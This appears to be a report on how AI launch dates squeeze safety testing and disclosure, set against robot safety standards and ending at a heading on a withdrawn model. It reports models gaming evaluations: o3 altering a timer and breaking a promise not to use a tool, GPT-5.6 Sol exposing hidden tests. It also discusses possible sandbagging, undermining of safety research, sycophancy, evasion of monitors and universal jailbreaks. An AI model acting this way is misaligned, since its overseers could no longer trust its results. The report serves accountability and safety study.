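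Safety standards require this kind of engineering. The main American standard for industrial robots, R15.06-2025, is the national version of the international standard ISO 10218. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that it sorts robots into classes and sets safety functions and test methods for each. It also includes earlier guidance on how hard a robot may press on or strike different parts of the body. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the standard now refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots because the robot is only one part of the system. For example, an arm that can safely hand someone a towel may be unsafe when it hands them a knife.

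Existing robot safety standards fit humanoids badly. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes that ISO 10218 does not apply to service or consumer robots. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, ranks stability as the top safety concern for humanoids and proposes that some standards bodies define how to measure it while others set rules for how a robot should behave when it starts to fall.

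ISO 25785-1, a standard for self-balancing robots, was still at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Sethi lists employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics among the leaders of the American delegation. Few people know more than they do about how these machines fall, but their employers benefit from rules that their own robots can meet.

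Companies will also need a lot of operating time to support a safety claim. To show with 95% confidence that a home robot injures someone less than once in ten years of use, a company would need about 30 robot-years without an injury, which 120 robots could accumulate in three months. Figure wants to ship more than 100,000 robots over four years. If each robot injured someone once every ten years, 100,000 of them would injure 10,000 people a year, so Figure would have to demonstrate a far lower rate. ISO 25785-1 won't require that evidence for home robots because it covers only industrial settings.

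## How have launch dates shortened the testing of AI models?

AI developers run short of testing time because they often finish the model late and because people have to design the tests and interpret the results. The trials themselves are quick. A developer can run thousands in a day, whereas a robot company has to wait for its machines to build up operating hours. The best-documented case of a developer running short of time is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 to power ChatGPT.

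### One week for GPT-4o

Several people who knew about OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o described it to the *Washington Post* for a July 2024 report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. That October it announced a preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the new testing rules.

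OpenAI's leaders chose a May launch date for GPT-4o. In April a member of the preparedness team realized that testing time would be tight and went to see company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested.

A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It arranged for human evaluators in different cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Safety Advisory Group, a new board, receives a scorecard of each model's risks and advises OpenAI's leaders. The team warned the board that it would have limited time to study the results.

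Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party. The team then did the evaluations in a single week, although some employees complained. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May.

One insider complained to the *Post* that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. These included the new voice feature, which was delayed until the fall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

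The two sides agree on most of the facts. The team finished its tests, and employees had expected the model to pass them. Nobody in the *Post*'s story claimed that the tests had missed a dangerous ability. The insider objected to the order of events, and the preparedness team's representative, who had arranged the fallback plan, partly agreed. He said that a week had been enough but that the timing was "squeezed", and he recalled the team saying afterward, "Let's not do it again." That is probably the most telling remark in the story, since he was there to defend the process. Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

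The party invitations are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies plan celebrations for launches they might still postpone, and an office party is easy to cancel. The invitations do suggest which result the leaders expected, and employees who had to report a problem that week would have known of that expectation.

The fallback plan was a good idea because a tested backup let OpenAI reject the new version and still keep its date. But the plan depended on the team finding a problem within the week and on leaders agreeing that it was alarming. If the result had been ambiguous, leaders would have had to choose between the model they wanted to show and an older one, with little time for their advisers to help.

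William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said in a podcast that he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left three months before GPT-4o came out, so he could not have been describing its final tests. If he was right, the pressure to meet launch dates existed before GPT-4o.

### Did OpenAI move the date to beat Google?

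GPT-4o's launch date is now an issue in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. They say Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new version of its Gemini model the next day. The family said in their original complaint that this deadline "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

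If the allegation is true, the launch date was unusually hard to move, because a company that wants headlines before a rival's event loses most of the benefit if it launches two days late.

There is little public evidence that OpenAI moved the launch date. It launched one day before Google's event, but it could have done so without changing an earlier plan. The complaint's account of the shortened testing relies on press reports and quotes the *Post*'s insider. The *Post* reported that employees had complained, but it did not mention Google's event or a later planned date. The lawyers also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time, which the *Post* did not report. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) gives the same account of the testing, with the same quotation about the party. Repeating the story in several lawsuits does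 not add to the evidence for it.

According to the complaint, the week of testing also replaced "months" of planned evaluation. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told TIME that OpenAI had done "a week of testing instead of months of testing" because it wanted to beat Gemini. The *Post*'s story doesn't include how long testing was planned to last, so it can't be used to confirm how much time the launch date removed.

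A judge may eventually see better evidence. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman.

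Coordination lets the families share discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. If OpenAI moved the launch date, there is almost certainly an email about it. But the judge may not need to decide why OpenAI launched when it did. A large part of the case depends on whether ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, in which case the stricter law on defective products wouldn't apply.

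### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers much less time than before. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the newspaper they had recently received "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers.

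One tester of o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, disagreed, saying the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

GPT-4's testers found some of its worrying abilities only two months into their work. Under the simple model used earlier, a week of testing would have about an 11% chance of finding a flaw that takes 60 days to find on average. One case can't establish that average, but it shows that at least one important discovery came much later in testing than the point at which some o3 testers had to stop.

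Part of the drop from six months may be harmless. GPT-4 was far more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, and its testers presumably spent some of their time working out what to look for. By 2025, testers had tests they could reuse. But the eight people who spoke to the *Financial Times* complained that testing had become less thorough, which better preparation doesn't explain. Their views may not be representative, because testers who were happy with their deadlines had less reason to talk to a reporter.

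Besides the number of days allowed for testing, they complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version of a model than the one it released, or cited an earlier model's results instead of testing the new one.

### What o3's outside testers said

METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, was one of the outside groups that tested OpenAI's o3. It said it tested the model "in a relatively short time" with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting higher performance with more effort. METR added that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

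In the system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that METR's work had spanned 15 days. The *Financial Times* reported that only some testers had less than a week, so the two accounts are consistent. OpenAI also shared some internal results with METR and helped METR interpret its own findings. However, METR evaluated earlier checkpoints rather than the released versions.

The same card covers work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, by the security firm Pattern Labs, and by American and British government institutes. Its section on outside assessors does not give a number of days for any of them.

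Testers found a lot in the time they had. METR estimated that o3 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, which was longer than METR had predicted from earlier models. It also caught the model cheating in about 1% of all attempts. Apollo found that o3 would promise a user not to use a particular tool and then use it anyway. Neither group thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe.

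Short testing is a bigger problem when testers find little. In 2024 METR tested o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, and found that it did no better than the best public models METR had already evaluated. But METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's abilities, which a developer must do to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

METR had even less time with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. METR said it received an earlier checkpoint a week before the release. Two months later, it had 15 days with o3, so not every tester was getting less time that spring.

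### Time pressure at Anthropic

Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in 2026, in a section of the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 titled "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Because time was short, staff had used the model, through the company's programming tool, to debug the software they were using to test it. The essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

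Suppose the test software marks a correct answer as wrong. A model that wanted to appear weak could leave that bug in place, and its developers would conclude that it lacked the ability. An honest model could also miss the bug, which seems much more likely. A person who reviewed the code carefully might catch it, but a team that has handed its debugging to the model for lack of time has little time for careful review. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, since few readers would have discovered it otherwise.

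The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had criticized OpenAI for its short evaluation periods, and in *Claude Opus 4.6* he extended the criticism to Anthropic. He wrote that its releases were now only a month or two apart and that outside testers got only days. He also objected that most of the model's system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude, with little human supervision. But he thought he would probably have supported releasing the model with Anthropic's existing precautions if the company had tested it properly. Mowshowitz also cites Peter Wildeford, who thought Anthropic had flimsy reasons for not applying stricter safeguards to the model.

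If a company releasing a model every six weeks returned to testing each one for six months, it would launch each model later and have at least four in testing at any time. By the time testers finished with one, its developers would have built several successors, and customers would be asking for the newest.

The table collects the testing periods that companies, testers or reporters have given.

| Model | Time | Who tested | Source |
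|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | OpenAI's staff or outside testers | TechBriefly, from the *Financial Times* |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | OpenAI's preparedness team | Sun Journal, from the *Washington Post* |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | One week before release, on an earlier checkpoint | METR | METR |
| o3 (April 2025) | Under a week | Some of the *Financial Times*' sources | City AM |
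| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 15 days, on earlier checkpoints | METR | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | "Only days" | Outside testers | Mowshowitz |

These periods are only roughly comparable. The GPT-4.5 figure is the time from METR's first access to the release, while the o3 figure is how long METR worked. The GPT-4o week covered only OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz didn't give a number for Opus 4.6.

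The table includes only developers whose testers disclosed something about their work. OpenAI's testers talked to reporters, and METR published the date it received the model, so OpenAI's presence in most of the rows isn't evidence that it tested less than its competitors.

### Can companies justify shorter tests?

OpenAI says it needs less time mainly because it has automated some of its tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. This is a good reason for established tests, since a program can send a model ten thousand dangerous requests overnight and having a person spend a month typing them would add no benefit.

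But someone still has to check that the scores reflect what the model can do. One of METR's tasks asks a model to make a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip, and a program times the result. In 5 of 24 experiments, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that it recorded a tiny run time. Judged by the automatic scores alone, o3 would have looked brilliant at the task. METR noticed the tampering and scored those attempts as zero. Developers can automate a check for a trick they already know about, but someone has to notice it the first time, often because a score looks too good.

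Companies can also argue that a new model differs little from one they have already tested. Later in 2026 Anthropic made a version of this argument for Claude Opus 4.8. It concluded that the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and that the risk of catastrophe remained low with its existing safeguards. This reasoning is sound if the company assessed the stronger model thoroughly. Anthropic also ran new evaluations of Opus 4.8, which did somewhat better than its predecessor in most cybersecurity tests run without safeguards.

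The argument has weaknesses. o3 exceeded METR's forecast, so developers can't count on the next model being a small step. Small steps also add up. Ten releases that are each 5% better on some measure produce a 63% improvement, which a company could miss if it compares each model only with the one before. Comparing every new model with one fixed, thoroughly tested model would show the total change.

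Similar abilities don't guarantee similar behavior either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which is known as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk before, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's admission that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that none of its evaluations tracked it. The two versions might have looked almost the same on a test of abilities.

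That episode also supports the best argument for launching early, that users find problems testers miss. People noticed the flattery almost at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The lawyers in the Raine case quote Altman defending this approach at a conference in April 2025, where he said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by putting them into the world and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low".

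Whether this works depends on the flaw. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had become too flattering, and they complained in public. A flaw that appears only after a vulnerable person has confided in the chatbot for months is much harder for the company to notice, and the person may not be able to report it. It is also harder for the company to notice when a model helps someone plan an attack, since that person has every reason to keep quiet. The stakes are low only if the company is right about what the model can do, which the testing was supposed to establish.

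A staged release can work well if the company holds back the riskiest parts. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o's voice feature. It launched the text model on the planned date and kept testing the voice feature. The delay disappointed users who had expected the feature at once, but gave OpenAI more time for testing without moving the main launch.

### What the number of days leaves out

How much testing fits into a week depends partly on the preparation done beforehand. OpenAI did dry runs and had evaluators on standby before its week of testing GPT-4o, so the team may have done more testing in those seven days than an unprepared group would do in a month. An outside tester who first sees a model on Monday and has to report on Friday may spend half the week getting the tools to work.

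The length of a testing period also doesn't show which version of a model people tested. For risks involving images, OpenAI had outside testers attack several checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, some of them nearly final. It pooled the results, so readers can't compare the last version with the earlier ones.

A model's safety score can depend on the choice of test. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published new scores for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The Raine family's lawyers, Edelson PC, say these imply that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, each asking one harmful question with no follow-up. On requests for instructions about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% with single prompts but 73.5% in conversations with several turns, so it failed roughly one time in four in those conversations. The conversations may also have been harder in other ways, but Edelson PC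 quotes OpenAI as saying that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

Another month of testing with single questions would have produced more perfect scores. A program can run a test conversation with several turns in minutes, so a team with only a week could have done this if someone had thought of it. That weakens the lawyers' claim that the rushed date caused the failure. The week the *Post* described was also for tests of catastrophic risks, such as helping with biological weapons, and those tests weren't designed to check how ChatGPT treats a teenager in distress. The deadline could still have contributed indirectly, because people in a hurry tend to run the tests they already have.

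The number of different tests matters too. Pattern Labs gave o3 four hard hacking challenges, and it solved none. If those four were a random sample of hard challenges, the 95% upper bound on the share it could solve would be 53%. Rerunning the same four for another two weeks would hardly lower that bound. To have about a 95% chance of seeing the cheating that METR found at least once, testers would need 13 attempts at the graphics-chip task, or around 300 at the 1% rate across all tasks.

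Finally, someone has to read the results while the company can still act on them. The *Post* reported that the preparedness team had told the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time with GPT-4o's results, but not whether this meant days or hours. If OpenAI had doubled the testing to two weeks by starting on an earlier checkpoint, and still launched on 13 May, the advisers would have had to read more results in the same time.

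## How do launches shape what AI companies say about safety?

Most people first hear about a new model's safety from the company launching it, often on the same day it releases demos and benchmark charts. The company's safety claims can mislead in three ways.

A company can make a claim before it has the evidence. A Neuralink engineer told a livestream audience that surgeons could easily remove the implant's threads while the FDA was still asking the company to show this. A company can also make a claim broader than its evidence, for example by testing only a chatbot's written answers and then calling the whole product safe, including voice and images. Or it can have good evidence but publish it late or never, so even if the claim is true, nobody outside the company can check it when it matters.

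When Google launched its first Gemini model in December 2023, it made a capability claim that went beyond its evidence. In a video, a person drew a duck and shuffled cups while Gemini appeared to watch and chat aloud. Google had actually given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the video's description, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but it didn't mention the stills or the typing. It explained the real method in a blog post for developers. Google said that the prompts and answers were real and that the video illustrated what such a product could be like. Tesla's Elluswamy defended the 2016 self-driving video in much the same way.

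### Rewriting "tested and safe"

Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot is "tested and safe", and that the main worry is help with biological weapons. Six specialists spent ten days trying to get usable instructions out of a late checkpoint. They made 3,000 attempts, and all of them failed. The company then trained the model a little more, which left one day for 300 attempts on the version it was about to release. Those failed too. A claim that matched this evidence would read something like this:

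> We expect skilled users writing in English to get usable help with a biological weapon in fewer than 1% of attempts in our app with its filters on. Our target was 0.1%. Six specialists made 300 attempts in one day on the version we are releasing, and 3,000 in ten days on an earlier one. None of these attempts succeeded. We have not tested other languages or conversations of more than 20 messages.

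The first sentence gives the conditions, the second gives the threshold, and the rest covers the effort and the remaining doubt. The 1% is the 95% upper bound from 300 clean attempts, which is ten times the company's target. The company could argue that the extra training barely changed the model, so the earlier 3,000 attempts also count and it has just about met the target. That may be a good argument, but readers of "tested and safe" wouldn't know the company was relying on it.

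A failure rate also describes some attacks poorly. A universal jailbreak gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests, so one success can lead to many more. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, and OpenAI said it had dealt with them before the public release. After a repair like that, the useful number is how many hours skilled attackers spent looking for another universal jailbreak without finding one.

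*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, would have developers routinely state whether they tested a different version from the one they released, whether they left out earlier results, and what legal or strategic limits applied to publication.

Real system cards contain far more detail than "tested and safe", but their summaries can be almost as vague. OpenAI writes in the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its safeguards are meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Readers have to work out from the rest of the card what OpenAI counts as sufficient.

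Vague thresholds also make it hard to hold a company to its safety commitments. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without precautions that its own safety framework required, the two sides argued over whether the framework's wording was ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Three late or missing documents in 2025

Companies handled the same gap differently in three 2025 launches. At a White House meeting in July 2023, several leading developers, including Google and OpenAI, promised to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the current best. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not sign that promise, but it did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which included openness about risk assessments and their outcomes.

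| Model | Released | Safety document | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Six-page card on 16 April, longer report in late June | Said it had kept its commitments |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate system card planned | Said the model was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | Card dated 20 August | Did not answer Fortune's questions |

According to the security-testing firm Promptfoo (2025), Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and called it the company's most capable model. Fortune (2025) reported that it still had no model card two weeks later. The card came 22 days after the launch, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate" and that a fuller report would follow once the final version was fully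 available.

Google's defense depends on treating the March release as a preview. That label delayed the paperwork, even though members of the public could already use the model. In August a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Google replied that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Fortune (2025). That may well be true, in which case Google had evidence it could have summarized in March.

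Google also removed a promise from its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The introduction originally said that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would appear regularly, "including one coming soon", but that sentence is missing from the introduction in the version updated on 9 May. Google may have decided to put the material in the longer report, but a reader who first opened the updated card wouldn't have known to look for anything else.

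OpenAI has the best defense of the three. Its promise covered only models more powerful than the current best, and it released a stronger model, o3, with a full system card in the same week as GPT-4.1. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) notes that GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. When a company decides which models are too weak to need a report, outsiders have to trust its judgment of the models' abilities, which are a large part of what a report would describe.

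xAI did the least. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, calling the omission "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but he was asking reasonable questions: which tests had xAI run, had it done them properly, and did the results call for more safeguards? Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results.

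xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries a date six weeks after Microsoft's listing puts the release. By then users had already found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and xAI had changed the model's instructions. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, did its own tests and found the model less aligned than others it offered and more likely to produce harmful content. A customer who wanted to know this in July couldn't have got it from xAI.

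### System cards in 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026, the day of the model's public launch. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), and dated the card 14 July, a shorter delay than before. The Midas Project argued that the company may have broken a California law that requires a report at launch.

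SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. The first nine pages of results cover coding, office work and search. The biology section describes Grok 4.5's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" without giving the threshold. SpaceXAI also calls the model robust because it complied with only 0.73% of forbidden requests under attack. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, a person who tried 100 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

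The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, covers nine companies. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, but its tables draw on the companies' own documents and survey answers, collected up to 3 June. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each released the same version of their flagship model that went through the final round of safety tests. Google had changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round but described the changes. This is an improvement on o3 the year before, when outside testers saw only earlier checkpoints. The institute found no statement either way for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

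Human uplift trials have become scarce. In these trials, researchers give some people access to a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do a dangerous or closely related task. The institute found no new uplift trial in the documents for any of the nine flagship models. Anthropic had run one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, which it released soon afterward. Recruiting and training volunteers takes time, so launch schedules are a plausible reason. Companies might also see less need for the trials once they have decided to apply strong biological safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7.

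Companies sometimes release a product that differs slightly from the model they tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the much more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card that covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for some risky tasks, including biology research. They later added a correction after readers pointed out that Pro is probably the same model with software that runs it several times and picks the best answer.

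That makes the omission less alarming, since a determined user could build something similar from Thinking. But it doesn't show that the two are equally capable. OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 for biological risk because running a model several times in parallel can raise its scores, and the standard version was already close to the threshold. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did the same for GPT-5.4.

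Other audits suggest that companies report abilities more readily than risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, products that carry out tasks with little supervision. Thirteen operated with a high degree of autonomy, and developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those.

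It is less clear whether disclosure is getting worse. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared successive releases within the same model family and found that disclosure fell more often than it rose. But the audit covered disclosure about training, not safety tests, and developers have had more time to add documents for older models.

Disclosure has improved on at least one safety topic. A monitor can read a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first standard release document to report how much this monitoring helps. OpenAI later reported a notable decline in that benefit for GPT-6 Astra, an unfavorable result for a new flagship. Google gave detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic publishes similar measures but defines them differently,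 so customers can't compare the companies' scores to pick the most transparent model.

A company can also publish an unfavorable safety result in a way that makes it easy to miss. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, compares Anthropic's card for the two Claude models with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's card reports a British government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic had placed this result beneath a reassuring headline, and they found a similar pattern in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5. They also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some areas.

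### Who controls the wording of outside tests?

Outside testers usually need the developer's permission to describe what they found in an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with testers. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work testers produce with them. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers and says payment never depends on the results.

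Once a model is public, anyone can retest it and publish the results freely. OpenAI therefore has the most control over outside findings before the launch, when those findings could most influence the release decision and the first news stories.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google each have the final say over what their system cards contain about outside tests. OpenAI shows testers its summaries beforehand so they can check the facts. Anthropic's testers may publish independently after the company reviews the text and possibly removes parts. Some testers don't want publicity, and government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR has obtained freer terms for a different kind of project, a report on risks at four companies that it could publish without the companies' approval.

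### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's 26 June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, is unusually open about these arrangements. In a note at the top, METR (2026) explains that it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

METR's access was good by the standards of earlier tests. It received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), as well as the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company and a guide to running the model with OpenAI's own coding software.

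As with o3, METR mainly measured the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR set Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated on them more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

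METR then had to decide how to score the cheating, and the result depended almost entirely on that choice:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have completed the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer rather than working it out. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this capable. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

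METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable, and METR was frank about its basis, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model it was assessing.

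METR also found the misbehavior somewhat reassuring. Sol's cheating was easy to see, and OpenAI had caught and reported other incidents itself, which suggests that the company would notice worse tendencies too. METR acknowledged that this inference works only while models misbehave openly. It wrote that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

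There is no sign that OpenAI softened the report. METR said it had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. The published text includes the embarrassing finding about cheating, and R&D World notes that OpenAI's own system card also reports cheating and fabricated research results. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

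### What "externally tested" means

When a company describes a model as "externally tested" in a launch announcement, readers can reasonably conclude that people outside the company tested some version of it, for some length of time, for some set of risks. If the company names the testers, readers can look for their reports. Unfavorable results in the system card are also fairly believable, because the company had little reason to invent them.

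The phrase doesn't mean that the testers thought the model was safe. METR concentrated on Sol's capabilities, so its report is weak evidence about the model's aims. Testers may also have worked on a different version from the one released, as the British institute did when it examined pre-release checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.7. They may have had little time, too, since OpenAI and Google told the Future of Life Institute that they gave outside testers at most two to three weeks of continuous access before release.

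Companies' own tests supply most of the evidence in a typical card, but the institute found no independent review of internal safety evaluations for any of the nine flagship models. OpenAI showed that such reviews are possible with its open-weight gpt-oss models. It spent several weeks sharing methods and results with outside assessors, changed its procedure in response, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

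### Isn't this more than most industries publish?

Companies can fairly reply that a long system card on launch day is more than the public gets in most industries. The robot makers and self-driving car developers described earlier published much less about their failures before putting machines near people. Criticism can also discourage openness, because a company that publishes nothing gives its critics no numbers to quote. The sevenfold increase that Simula criticized had been published by Anthropic's own researchers.

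The comparison is too favorable to AI companies in one respect, though. A drug maker may tell the public little on launch day, but the FDA has already examined its trial data and could have refused approval. In many cases, no regulator with that power has seen the results behind a system card, so the public has to rely more on the card itself.

Security is a good reason to leave some things out of a card. A card would do harm if it printed a working attack on common software or the prompts that got a model to explain a dangerous experiment. Companies also need to keep some test questions secret so that later models don't learn the answers in training. But these reasons don't justify omitting how many days the tests took, which version the testers used or whether the company finished all the tests it had planned. Even when a result must stay secret, the card can usually say that something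 was left out. California's law lets developers remove sensitive material if they describe what kind of material they removed, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

A card published on launch day also comes too late for outsiders to question it before the release. METR's report on Sol appeared 13 days before the model's public release, during a preview for selected partners. OpenAI still had time to respond to the findings before the launch.

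## When have AI companies let a launch date slip?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch within weeks. Zeff (2026) broke the news in the *Wall Street Journal* story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, and called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Two months later Anthropic announced that it was holding back new models for at least six weeks.

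If a company never announced a launch date, it can move the date without telling anyone, so the known cases are those that a company disclosed or a reporter uncovered. These cases can't show how often companies delay a model, but they give some idea of what lets a company wait.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-6.1 Astra

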